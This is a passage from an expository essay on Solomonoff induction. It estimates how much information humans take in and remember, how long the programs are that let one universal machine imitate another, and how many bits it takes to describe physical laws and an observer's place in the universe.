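The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites that reply as an example of resistance to the claim. However, Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. So 10 bits a second is a reasonable limit on what a person can deliberately notice and report, but it is too low for everything the nervous system does.

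### What people keep

Memory could in principle hold far more than 10 bits a second would supply over a lifetime. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by five bits for the strength of each, and get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They call this a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* similarly objects to all such counts because the brain is highly redundant and the existence of a synapse doesn't show that it adds to memory.

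The psychologist Thomas Landauer avoided this problem in 1986 by working from people's scores on memory tests. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes some of his methods. In one, Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code. If the codes are short, a new picture will often match an old one by accident, and people will wrongly think they have seen it before. He could therefore use the accuracy of people's answers to estimate the length of the codes, which came to 10 to 14 bits a picture. For words, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. The different methods all led to an estimate of around 10⁹ bits in total.

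That is about a sixth of what 10 bits a second would supply in thirty waking years. After a critic challenged the estimates in 1988, Landauer replied that they describe how much people remember, not their underlying cognitive capacities. A person may well be able to store more than 10⁹ bits without ever doing so.

Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate is for language alone. They compare a learner's uncertainty before and after learning English and count the difference as information learned. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits:

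| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) |
|---|---|
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 |
| Sequences of sounds in words | 400,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 |
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Syntax | 697 |

The figure for meanings assumes 40,000 words and idioms, each with a position in a space of 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. It is also the least certain figure. If children were born with 40,000 concepts and only had to match words to them, they would need about 554,000 bits, while more dimensions and finer distinctions would raise the number to 40 million. For syntax, Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences with different structures and counted the possible ways of grouping the words in each. The overall total could be from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and it leaves out information such as conversational conventions and tone of voice. The best guess works out to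 about 1,900 bits a day over eighteen years, or 0.03 bits per waking second.

This estimate comes closer than the others to a count of bits of evidence. Suppose a child begins with 2⁶⁹⁷ equally probable grammars and ends up nearly certain of the right one. The probability of that grammar has doubled about 697 times, so the evidence has overcome a prior disadvantage of about 697 bits. By the same reasoning, learning a whole language would mean overcoming a disadvantage of millions of bits. However, Mollica and Piantadosi assume a learner with almost no initial preferences, and a child whose inborn biases favor the correct language would need less evidence.

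### Which total applies to which learner

The estimates can now go side by side. The last two are amounts that a person ends up with, so they have no rate.

| What the estimate counts | Source | Bits a second | Lifetime total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones in one eye | Zheng and Meister | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Placeholder, with no time off for sleep | Carlsmith | 8 × 10⁷ | 7.6 × 10¹⁶ |
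| Ceiling for one optic nerve | Zheng and Meister | 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Signal in one optic nerve, natural scenes | Koch and colleagues | 8.75 × 10⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Signal reaching the visual cortex | *The restless brain* | 10⁴ | 6 × 10¹² |
| Conscious awareness | *The restless brain* | 100 or fewer | up to 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Performance in tasks | Zheng and Meister | 10 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Everything a person remembers | Landauer | – | 10⁹ |
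| Knowledge of a language | Mollica and Piantadosi | – | 1.25 × 10⁷ |

The total falls between the cones and the optic nerve because real scenes use little of the cones' capacity and the retina removes much of the repetition. Most of the later drop comes from selection. At a party, the ears pick up every conversation in the room, but a listener can follow only one. People then forget much of what they attended to, and what they remember about any one subject, such as language, is a small part of everything they remember.

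Solomonoff's learner conditions on the entire string of observations, with no limits on attention or memory, so its total belongs near the top of the table. If the string is everything the two optic nerves carry, Koch and colleagues' rate gives about 10¹⁶ bits, or somewhat less because the eyes see mostly the same scene. That is around a seventh of Carlsmith's placeholder. Both figures count bits of data rather than bits of evidence.

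Data that compression would remove can still inform an ideal learner, because good compression requires already knowing the regularities. A letter of English carries about one bit for someone who knows the language, and up to 4.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 26) for someone who knows only the alphabet. A learner with an unhelpful universal machine could start out similarly ignorant of nearly everything, including the fact that neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike. It would have to learn such regularities from the repetition that a compressed signal lacks. For this learner, the total can change by a factor of nearly 200 depending on whether the retina counts as part of the learner or part of the world.

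For a human learner, the best starting figure is 6 × 10⁹ bits, about a millionth of what one optic nerve carries. People can forget data and still keep the benefit of the evidence, so Landauer's estimate that people remember 10⁹ bits is not a stricter limit. For example, ten thousand flips of the 60 per cent coin give about 290 bits of evidence against a fair coin, and someone who remembers only the number of heads, which takes 14 bits, keeps all of that evidence.

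Forgetting does harm when a person later thinks of a new hypothesis. Suppose that, after the 10,000 flips, someone wonders whether heads tend to follow tails. The number of heads does little to test this, and the person has forgotten the order of the flips. Solomonoff's learner never has this problem because it starts with every computable hypothesis. A person thinks of most hypotheses partway through life and can test them only against new observations and whatever memory or written records have preserved.

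## How long a program does one universal machine need to imitate another?

Theorists rarely calculate the compiler constant, and their theorems usually end with "plus a constant" and hold whatever its value. But a few researchers have chosen particular machines, written out the programs and counted the bits. According to Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, Gregory Chaitin proposed this approach and called it "concrete" algorithmic information theory. The programs that make one of these machines imitate another are between a few bits and a few thousand bits long. Each length is only an upper limit on the compiler constant, since a shorter program may exist.

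### Interpreters that people have written

Some of the shortest examples are in binary lambda calculus, a programming language that the computer scientist John Tromp invented in 2004. It uses strings of bits to write lambda calculus, a system from the 1930s in which everything is a function. The code 00 starts the definition of a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero refers to a function's input. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. If the machine's input starts with these four bits, the machine copies the rest of the input to its output.

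*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents compact interpreters for binary lambda calculus, and Tromp's online guide, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, prints the universal machine in full. This machine is an interpreter written in binary lambda calculus itself, and it is 232 bits (29 bytes) long. It reads an encoded function from the front of its input, decodes it and runs it on the rest. The 232 bits don't include the rules for applying functions, which the machine running the interpreter must already have.

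That figure is the length of a machine's description of itself. The compiler constant from any machine to itself is zero, because it needs no prefix. Stay's language Keraia has an even shorter self-interpreter, the six-bit string 111000, which means roughly "apply the identity function to what follows". It can be this short because Stay built an interpreter into the meaning of Keraia's symbol 0. The length of a self-interpreter therefore depends mostly on how the designer arranged the language, and gives little idea of how far the language is from any other or how natural it is.

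Interpreters for a different language are more informative. Brainfuck is a deliberately minimal language with eight one-character instructions, and Tromp gives a 829-bit interpreter for it in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads whole bytes. Tromp also wrote an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in C, as an entry in the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Without its decorative layout, it takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits. Justine (2022) wrote one for an ordinary 64-bit PC processor that takes 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits. The first figure excludes the C compiler, and the second excludes the processor and the Linux operating system. Excluding them is correct if the learner's machine already includes them, but on a simpler machine they would add to the program's length.

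Chaitin's universal machines are based on the programming language LISP. A program for such a machine is a string of bits that begins with a LISP expression specifying which other machine to imitate. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin explains that he measures the lengths of these bit strings. The LISP text that defines the universal machine has a separate length, which in the book version is only 26 characters, or 182 bits at seven bits a character. But Chaitin's LISP has built-in operations for reading and evaluating an expression, so the 26 characters mostly call an existing interpreter.

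Chaitin also measured prefixes for particular jobs. One makes the machine read a string in which every bit appears twice, so that 0011001101 produces 0101 (the unequal pair at the end marks the stopping point). This prefix was 469 bits long in the book version and 140 bits in the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, after Chaitin had redesigned the machine. The prefix for running two programs in turn and pairing their outputs fell from 140 bits to 56. The jobs stayed the same, so much of the original length came from the notation. A later course, also called *The Limits of Mathematics*, uses eight bits a character, which would make the doubled-bit prefix 160 bits long instead of 140. Chaitin notes there that LISP's syntax rules make some of those bits redundant.

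Measured lengths for making one machine do another's job:

| Machine that does the imitating | What it imitates | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | A machine that copies its input | 4 |
| Keraia | Itself | 6 |
| Chaitin's LISP machine, redesigned | A reader of doubled bits | 140 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Binary lambda calculus, byte version | Brainfuck | 829 |
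| PC processor with Linux | Binary lambda calculus | 3,064 |
| C | Binary lambda calculus | 5,200 |

Only the last three rows show one universal machine imitating a different one. The interpreters in those rows range from under a thousand bits to a little over five thousand. People wrote them to compete or show off, so they are much shorter than ordinary software would be, which gives a tighter upper limit on the compiler constant.

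### What the size of a Turing machine leaves out

An older contest to find small universal Turing machines measures size differently, by counting a machine's internal states and the symbols it can write on its tape. In 1956 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how small such a machine could be. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the results. Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols in 1962, and several others of similar size are now known.

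Minsky's machine has seven states and four symbols, so it needs 28 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule specifies one of four symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of seven states to enter, which gives 56 options. The whole table therefore takes 28 × log₂(56), or about 163 bits. Neary and Woods also describe machines with as few as two states and four symbols, whose tables would take only 32 bits. But those machines work only if a fixed pattern repeats along the tape forever in both directions, and the 32 bits don't include that pattern.

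The conversion gives the length of a machine's description, not the length of its programs. Minsky's machine imitates a *2-tag system*, which repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, adds a corresponding block of symbols to the end and deletes the first two symbols. A 2-tag system can do anything a Turing machine can, but the original method for imitating a Turing machine wrote the contents of its tape in unary, where the number n takes n marks. A 20-bit string, read as a number, can then need about a million marks.

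Neary and Woods, who were interested in speed, replaced this method with a more efficient one. They showed that the small machines take only polynomially longer than the machines they imitate, when everyone had thought the slowdown was exponential. But invariance requires the imitation to add at most a constant number of bits to every program, and a fast imitation can still add more. If it doubled the length of each program, for example, it would add a thousand bits to a thousand-bit program and a million bits to a million-bit program.

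Stay shows that even elegant languages can fail this test. Iota is a language with a single basic function, written 0, and a single operation, written 1, which applies one function to another. It can compute anything computable. But a string of ones and zeros is a valid Iota program only if each 1 is followed by exactly two expressions, the function and its argument. As programs get longer, the number of valid ones grows a little more slowly than the number of bit strings, so some million-bit strings need Iota programs at least 30 bits longer than themselves. For billion-bit strings, the excess is about 45 bits. This excess is small but grows without limit, so no finite compiler constant covers it.

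Stay fixes this by adding an operation to the language that reads raw bits from the input. An interpreter written in Iota can then read another machine's program directly, using one bit of input for each bit of that program. A small Turing machine would need a similar way to read raw bits. Below, "universal machine" means one that passes the test, as the invariance theorem requires.

### The estimate of "a few hundred bits"

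In a 2008 discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Brief Break*, one commenter gave a rough estimate of the compiler constant, writing that many simple Turing machines need only "a few hundred bits of input" to imitate one another. The commenter is almost certainly Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Others address him as Shane, and he links to a thesis he calls his own on the website that hosts Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence*.

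Legg gives no references for the figure, but it fits the measurements for tiny languages. For C or a PC processor, a few thousand bits would be more accurate. There is also a general reason to expect modest numbers for machines with small rule tables. Once a learner's machine has a program that can run any Turing machine from its table, imitating a particular one costs at most that program plus the table. Legg mentions a universal machine with two states and three symbols, whose table has six rules with twelve options each and so takes about 22 bits. He argues that nobody could hide much in so small a space. (Whether a machine of that size counts as universal depends on the conventions. Neary and Woods mention a claim, without a published proof, that none is universal if one rule is reserved for halting.)

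Legg then adds a few hundred bits to the complexity of the source in Solomonoff's bound. He thinks this matters if the learner has only a few bytes of data, but not if it has a few kilobytes or more. This is right for data that discriminate well between hypotheses. If the source is deterministic, an extra 300 bits adds at most 300 occasions on which the learner gives the correct bit a probability below one half, and a kilobyte contains 8,000 bits. For the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, collecting 300 bits of evidence takes about 10,300 flips, or 1.3 kilobytes if each flip is one bit. For the 51 per cent coin it takes about 130 kilobytes, far more than the few that Legg suggests. Outweighing even a constant of 5,200 bits would take only about 180,000 flips of the 60 per cent coin, or 22 kilobytes.

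A commenter called Tim objected in the same discussion that "there is no bound" unless one first restricts the choice of machines, and that even 100 bits is a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in probability, which could matter a great deal when comparing the short theories that scientists often use. Legg replied that the factor is small once there is a moderate amount of data. Both can be right, depending on the theories. If two theories predict different results for experiments that people have carried out many times, the data will soon outweigh a 100-bit difference between them. If the theories have agreed about every observation so far, the data has not reduced that difference at all, however much data there is.

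Legg defends the restriction to simple machines by writing that the aim is to measure the information in the string, not in "some crazy complex reference machine". His estimate therefore applies to machines that people find simple, while Tim's objection is about all universal machines.

### How many machines are close to a given one?

Tim's point follows from a count of the available prefixes. Let U be the learner's machine, and consider all the prefixes of at most k bits that one could place at the front of its input. There is one empty prefix, and there are two prefixes of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes

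1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1.

Each prefix makes U behave like at most one machine, so U can imitate fewer than 2^(k+1) machines with distinct behaviour using prefixes of k bits or fewer. For k = 300, this limit is about 4 × 10⁹⁰. There are infinitely many universal machines with distinct behaviour, so all but finitely many of them require a prefix longer than 300 bits. The same is true for every other value of k, including the roughly 10¹⁶ bits of data that two optic nerves carry in a lifetime, so no finite number of bits is enough for every machine.

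The qualification "distinct behaviour" is important because Stay defines a machine as a function from programs to outputs, so Carlsmith's machine with junk instructions counts as the same machine as one without them. The slowness of the imitations that Neary and Woods worked to speed up doesn't matter here either, because extra steps increase the running time but not the program's length.

A machine can read bits it ignores without any effect on its prior, as long as those bits can take any value. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter uses only three of the eight bits in each character of a program. Each instruction therefore has 32 equivalent characters, and in random coin tosses their probabilities add up to 32 × 2⁻⁸, or 2⁻³, the same as for a three-bit code. Requiring particular bits does lower a program's probability, because random tosses seldom produce them.

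The counting argument doesn't by itself support Carlsmith's suspicion that most compiler constants are larger than a lifetime's information, because "most" has no meaning here until the machines are given weights. The weights can't all be equal, because the probabilities of infinitely many machines would then add up to either zero or infinity, rather than one.

One could instead list infinitely many machines, no two with the same behaviour, and ask what share of the first N lie within k bits of U. Only finitely many machines on the list do, so the share approaches zero as N grows, whatever the order of the list. In this sense, nearly all machines are far from U. But this doesn't show that the machines people actually use are far from U, just as the fact that nearly all possible books are more than a billion pages long doesn't show that the books in a library are that long.

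Every machine is some finite number of bits from U. For any genuine probability distribution over machines, however, there is a number k such that a machine drawn at random has a 99 per cent chance of being within k bits of U. If half the probability goes to binary lambda calculus and half to Brainfuck, and U is also binary lambda calculus, k is less than a thousand or so. A distribution that left out every machine within 10¹⁷ bits of U would make all the constants larger than a lifetime's data. Carlsmith's suspicion is true for the second distribution and false for the first, and mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer either.

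One could choose the other machine by feeding random bits to U until they form a complete description of a machine. Short descriptions would then be the most likely, and many of the constants would be small. But this would be circular, because someone who started from a different U would get different weights.

### Why direction matters

Another problem with using the count to support Carlsmith is that it starts from one machine and counts the others that this machine can imitate with a short program. Carlsmith worries about a learner who picks an arbitrary machine U and needs to imitate a good one, V. In that case V is fixed and U varies, and the count doesn't limit how many choices of U can imitate V with a short program.

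Any machine F can be combined with V into a new machine. If the first bit of the input is 1, the combined machine treats the rest as V would. If the first bit is 0, it treats the rest as F would. The combined machine is universal because V is, and it needs only a one-bit prefix to imitate V, however complicated F is. Each F gives a different combined machine, so infinitely many machines can imitate V with a one-bit prefix, which is the direction of imitation that matters to the learner.

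This changes the significance of the programming language in the first section that has a long irregular string built in. Suppose the string is a million bits long and F prints it whatever its input is. An ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the combined machine, because the built-in string makes the combined machine very hard to describe. But the combined machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. By the inequality for log loss, a learner who starts with the combined machine will therefore never be more than one bit worse off, on any sequence, than a learner who starts with the ordinary machine.

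The reverse can also happen. A machine could reserve its short programs for a few fixed outputs and run ordinary programs only after a billion ones in a row. An ordinary machine could imitate it with a short program, since checking for a billion ones takes only a 30-bit counter. But a learner who started from this machine would need a billion bits to imitate the ordinary one. So the length of a machine's description is a poor guide to how many extra bits a learner needs when starting from it, and no finite limit covers all machines in this direction either.

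The commenters on *Brief Break* came close to this point. One of them, Toby, asked Legg to consider a universal machine on which the program for adding one to a number is unimaginably long, while all the short programs do things that look crazy to us. Toby pointed out that such a machine might look simple by its own standard, because it might need only a one-bit program to imitate itself. Legg answered that if the machine were physically trivial, a simple Turing machine could simulate it down to the quantum level with a fairly short program. He concluded that no physically trivial machine could behave as Toby described.

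Legg's simulation would limit the length of the program that the simple Turing machine needs to imitate Toby's. But a learner stuck with Toby's machine needs a program that imitates the simple one, and the simulation does not limit that program's length. The length Toby chose, 3^^^3, is so large that no physical device could count up to it, so Legg may be right about that particular machine. If Toby had chosen a billion bits instead, a small and simple device would be enough.

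Each measured length also limits the loss in only one direction. The 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter is written in the byte version of binary lambda calculus, so it limits how much a learner who starts with that language can lose by not having started with Brainfuck. It does not limit the loss of a learner who starts with Brainfuck when the truth is short in binary lambda calculus. That limit would require an interpreter written in Brainfuck, which Tromp leaves as an exercise "for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". An ordinary PC can run binary lambda calculus with a 3,064-bit interpreter, which limits how much a learner who starts with the PC can lose relative to one who starts with binary lambda calculus.

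The lengths worked out above for the small Turing machines all concern programs that let other machines imitate them, which is the less useful direction. The 163-bit table for Minsky's machine helps to limit how long a program another machine needs to imitate his. A learner who started with Minsky's machine would first have to give it a way to read raw bits, and then write an interpreter for a better machine as rules for a 2-tag system. The size of the table doesn't limit how long that program would be.

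## How many bits does it take to specify the truth?

The compiler constant and K, the complexity of the source on a good machine, together limit a learner's total expected excess log loss. For a person, the source is whatever produces their observations, namely the world and their place in it.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, lists what a full description of such a source has to contain: the initial conditions of the universe, the laws by which it changes, the outcomes of chance events, the observer's location and the observer's powers of perception. Hutter puts the description into two programs. One generates the history of the universe, and the other picks out of that history the bits that the observer receives. What matters is their combined length. (This assumes, as Solomonoff's method does, that a computer could generate the universe.)

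Without the second program, a useless theory could look unbeatable. Suppose someone writes the whole numbers in binary, one after another, as a single endless string (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A very short program can print this string, which contains every finite pattern of bits, including a recording of our universe's entire history. But Hutter points out that nobody can predict anything from the string without knowing where to look, and specifying the place takes as many bits as the recording.

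*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) proposes a program that runs every possible program. It runs the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on, so it eventually computes every moment of every computable universe. Schmidhuber argues that this takes far fewer bits than computing one arbitrary universe, and *The New AI* describes the method as, in a certain sense, the simplest theory of everything. But the method doesn't reduce K, because the observer's program must still specify the program that generates our universe in order to find our universe in all that output. Hutter concludes that the total is slightly longer than that program alone.

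### Laws and constants

Hutter's estimate for the laws covers gravity and the Standard Model, the theory of all the other known forces. The equations and constants would fill about one page, the definitions of the symbols a second page, and the basic mathematics a third page. Hutter guesses that a C program that simulates the universe from these laws would take ten pages, or 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits. The shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

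Hutter calls these numbers "only a quick rule-of-thumb guess". He did not write the program, so the numbers are not firm upper limits, unlike the lengths of the existing interpreters in the last section. He also warns that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't obvious how to turn them into a simulation.

Nielsen, Surlykke and Rugh, in *Seeking inspiration from the Standard Model in order to go beyond it*, estimated that a deeper theory would still have to explain only about 200 bits. They divided each constant's value by its measurement uncertainty and took the base-2 logarithm, so a constant known to one part in a thousand counts as ten bits. They added a few bits for constants of a surprising size. The constants came to between 143 and 155 bits. Discrete features, such as the types of particle and the number of dimensions, came to 115 bits, which four general assumptions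 reduced to 21. Gravity added about ten.

These 200 bits don't include the framework of quantum field theory. Nielsen and colleagues say that teaching it to a layman or an alien would take "a huge amount of information", which they had no reason to count. A universal machine has no physics built in unless its designer adds it, so K has to include the framework. That probably explains most of the gap between their 200 bits and Hutter's thousands.

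Their count also rises whenever physicists measure a constant more precisely, so K needs a rule for how many digits to include. Hutter's rule, as for the bias of a coin, is to use about ½ log₂ n bits if n observations bear on the constant. With 10¹⁶ such observations, 20 constants would need about 27 bits each, or 530 in total. Ordinary life requires fewer bits. In the blog post *Our simple little universe*, the physicist Sean Carroll counts about ten constants that matter to human existence, to three digits or fewer, and allows 10 to 15 bits for each, or 100 to 150 in total.

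Nobody can expect to find the exact minimum. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) explains that no general method can compute the most concise description of a set of physical laws. A working program would give an upper limit, but we usually couldn't prove that no shorter one exists.

### The starting state and the observer's place

Nobody seems to have published a figure in bits for the initial conditions. Tegmark (1996) argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that the number is small. Cosmologists usually model the density of the early universe as random variation with the same statistics everywhere, which a single function of distance can describe. Tegmark supposes that the initial quantum state was about that simple, and that gravity then amplified microscopic fluctuations into galaxies. If so, a short program could generate a universe that looks very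 complicated.

This argument assumes that the initial state is simple, and a typical state would be far more complex. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes a comparison from Tegmark's later work. A few equations specify the set of all solutions to Einstein's theory for a simple kind of fluid, but specifying one typical solution requires "vast amounts of initial data". If our universe had started in a typical state, the initial conditions could be by far the largest part of K.

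Specifying the time since the Big Bang adds little to the length of the description. *Law without law* (2017) observes that, on Tegmark's view, the laws, the initial state and the elapsed time together concisely describe the present quantum state. *The Observer World* (2026) calculates that 203 bits are enough to number every moment since the Big Bang, even in steps of the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

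Hutter estimates how many bits a program needs to locate one person. Roughly 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed in the visible universe, so if the program sorts them by date of birth, the Sun's position in the list takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Coordinates in space and time would take more bits, but still very few compared with the number needed for the laws of physics.

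This estimate doesn't cover everything the program has to do. To count stars and people, the program has to recognise them in the output of a physics simulation. Once it has found the right person, it must turn the activity in that person's nerves into a stream of data. Hutter includes this conversion in the observer's program but gives no length for it, and it could easily take more than 111 bits.

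### What chance adds

Chance outcomes seem to pose a much bigger problem, because there are so many of them. A deterministic program must contain the result of every random event that affects the data, while a probability distribution only needs to give the odds. But using either kind of hypothesis leads to the same predictions.

For example, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has a deterministic program of 1,004 bits in binary lambda calculus, made up of a four-bit copying program followed by the flips themselves. This program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴. If one instead treats "the coin is fair" as a single hypothesis with a four-bit program, its prior weight is 2⁻⁴ and it gives the sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the product is again 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴.

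For a biased coin, the deterministic program can use a code that gives likely outcomes fewer bits than unlikely ones. Schmidhuber describes the history of a universe with random events in this way. With the 60 per cent coin, a head takes 0.737 bits and a tail takes 1.322, for an average of 0.971 bits a flip. Suppose, as before, that the rules for this coin take 300 bits more than the rules for a fair one. After 10,300 flips, the comparison is:

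| | Extra bits for the rules | Bits for the outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent coin | 300 | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,300 | 10,300 |

The two descriptions are equally long after 10,300 flips, the same number as in the calculation with likelihood ratios. Both use at least 10,000 bits to record the outcomes, and these bits cancel from the odds. Only the difference of 0.029 bits per flip counts as evidence.

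Hutter uses the same cancellation to compare theories that explain only some of the data. He adds to each theory a table of the observations it gets wrong or doesn't cover. For example, neither of two rival models of the planets predicts the positions of cars, so both tables contain the same entries for cars, and he can leave those entries out of the comparison.

Chance events that never affect the observer's data don't lower a theory's total weight either. A program that simulates the whole universe might need random bits for events in distant galaxies, but those bits can take any value without changing the observer's data, like the ignored bits in Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter.

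Different accounts of quantum mechanics put the random bits in different parts of the description. Suppose a physicist measures the spin of 1,000 particles, each with an even chance of "up" or "down". On the textbook account, the outcomes are 1,000 random bits. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, study Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic alternative. In their simplest example, a particle that starts in the top half of its region goes up and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. They show that if the initial positions are random in a precise sense, roughly that no computable test can single them out as special, then any experiment that follows a computable procedure produces the standard quantum statistics. The 1,000 bits are then part of the initial conditions.

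In the many-worlds account, every sequence of results occurs in some branch of the universe, so the 1,000 bits specify the physicist's branch. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* suggests that many worlds fits poorly with a program that first runs the universe and then locates the observer, because a many-worlds universe is so much bigger. But the extra bits needed to find the right branch are the ones the textbook account attributes to chance. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* makes a related objection to Tegmark, about whether physics deals with the information in the whole universe or only with what observers see in their own branch. Solomonoff's learner has to predict what appears in its own branch, so its data can be complex even if the universe is simple.

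The cancellation fails if one rival doesn't need the random bits. Schmidhuber suggests that quantum noise may come from a short program and only look random. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprint a later abstract in which he asks whether a short, fast program could compute the precise history of our universe, and calls for a search. A 10,000-bit program of this kind would overtake the random account after about 10,000 fair outcomes, because it would predict each one with certainty. No known test has found a pattern in quantum coin flips, but this doesn't rule out a short program, since the binary digits of π also look patternless and a short program can print them.

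The forum post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* objects that Solomonoff's learner should expect patterns in random coin flips. After a million flips, every surviving program already accounts for them, and "continue with heads" is a short instruction. The learner should therefore give a run of 1,000 heads more probability than a particular patternless sequence. The objection is correct. If the instruction to stop copying after a million flips and print heads takes 40 extra bits, the run has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In the 2007 paper on universal prediction, Hutter finds a similar effect at any easily described position in a sequence, and calls such positions "magic numbers".

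2⁻⁴⁰ is about one in a trillion. The post goes further and suggests that simple continuations should outweigh everything else and produce a bias that experiments could detect. This is wrong on machines that keep reading random input, because the four-bit copying program retains most of the weight and splits it evenly between heads and tails at every flip. By dominance, the learner's total log loss is at most four bits more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair, however many flips there are.

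The breakdown of K for the real world is therefore:

| Part of the description | Estimate (bits) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, with constants | 16,000 to 160,000 | Hutter's guess |
| Constants and particle types, given the framework | about 200 | Nielsen and colleagues |
| Initial conditions | no figure | small if Tegmark's assumption is right |
| Chance outcomes | 0 | hypotheses are probability distributions |
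| Observer's location | 111 | Hutter's count |
| Observer's perception | no figure | – |

The first row already includes the second. All the estimates assume a machine on which ordinary mathematics can be described reasonably briefly, and a worse machine would add its compiler constant.

### Predicting well without finding the truth

A learner might want to predict its observations, discover the true laws, or find out which of several accounts is true when they all predict the same observations. The error bound covers only prediction.

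The true laws may contain details that never affect a person's data. Carroll's example is the mass of the top quark, which makes no difference to most people's lives, so someone could predict everything they ever see without knowing it. The K in the bound is the length of the shortest program that gives the right probabilities for the learner's own data, which may be shorter than a description of the real world. The bound also doesn't ensure that the learner rejects grue-like rivals before the date when their predictions change, but only limits the prediction error when that date arrives.

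We can't use evidence to choose between two accounts that predict exactly the same data. Textbook quantum mechanics and the Bohmian theory are one example, at least for experiments that follow computable procedures. McQueen and Müller disagree about a more radical case. One of them believes in an external physical world, while the other defends *algorithmic idealism*, which holds that an observer's momentary states are fundamental, that they succeed one another with probabilities like Solomonoff's, and that a shared physical world emerges from them. The two views are supposed to make the same predictions for ordinary human observers. McQueen and Müller argue about whether idealism is coherent and whether it solves certain puzzles, such as what to expect if random fluctuations somewhere in the universe have produced copies of you.

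In such cases, the choice of machine permanently affects the learner's beliefs. Suppose one account is 50 bits shorter on U and the other is 50 bits shorter on V. A learner who uses U will always favour the first account by 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) to one, and a learner who uses V will favour the second by the same odds. Both could make excellent predictions, yet each would be practically certain that the other was wrong about what exists. If Carlsmith's phrase "close to the truth" covers questions like these, no amount of evidence is enough to outweigh the choice of machine.

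### How a rough model helps

If the aim is only to predict, a learner may need far fewer than K bits. By dominance, as Hutter shows in the 2007 paper, Solomonoff's learner can take advantage of any computable predictor, even if that predictor is wrong about the source. Let R be a rough model. Apart from a constant for the coin-toss version of the prior,

(learner's excess log loss) ≤ (length of R's program) + (R's excess log loss).

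The inequality holds for every model R, so the lowest limit that any model gives for the amount of data so far applies to the learner.

Suppose the true laws take 160,000 bits and a rough model takes 1,000. The rough model is slightly inaccurate and loses an extra 0.001 bits per observation. The limits on the learner's total excess log loss are then:

| Observations | Limit from the true laws (bits) | Limit from the rough model (bits) |
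|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 160,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 160,000 | 1,001,000 |

If each observation is one bit, a learner who always guessed 50–50 would lose only 10,000 bits over the first 10,000 observations, so the true laws give no useful limit over that period. The rough model limits the loss to about 1,000 bits. After a million observations, Solomonoff induction's average excess loss is at most 0.002 bits, so its probabilities are typically within about three percentage points of the true ones. The true laws give a better limit than the rough model only after about 159 million observations.

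Real science has many models like this. Hutter notes that Einstein's theory predicts the planets' positions to more digits than Newton's, but Newton's is accurate enough for most purposes. Predicting the path of a thrown ball requires even less, and someone can learn to catch one without knowing any physics.

Past observations can also supply much of the information in K. Hutter imagines a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The usual bound allows something like a million errors, but the learner should make very few more once it has seen the picture. Hutter gives a second bound that reflects this. It limits the expected future error by the length of the shortest program for the source when that program can consult everything the learner has seen, plus a small term that depends on the number of observations. This bound is much lower than the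 usual one only if the past contains the relevant information. A person's home and friends would likewise take many bits to describe from scratch but become predictable once familiar.

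## Does a large amount of data amount to a large amount of evidence?

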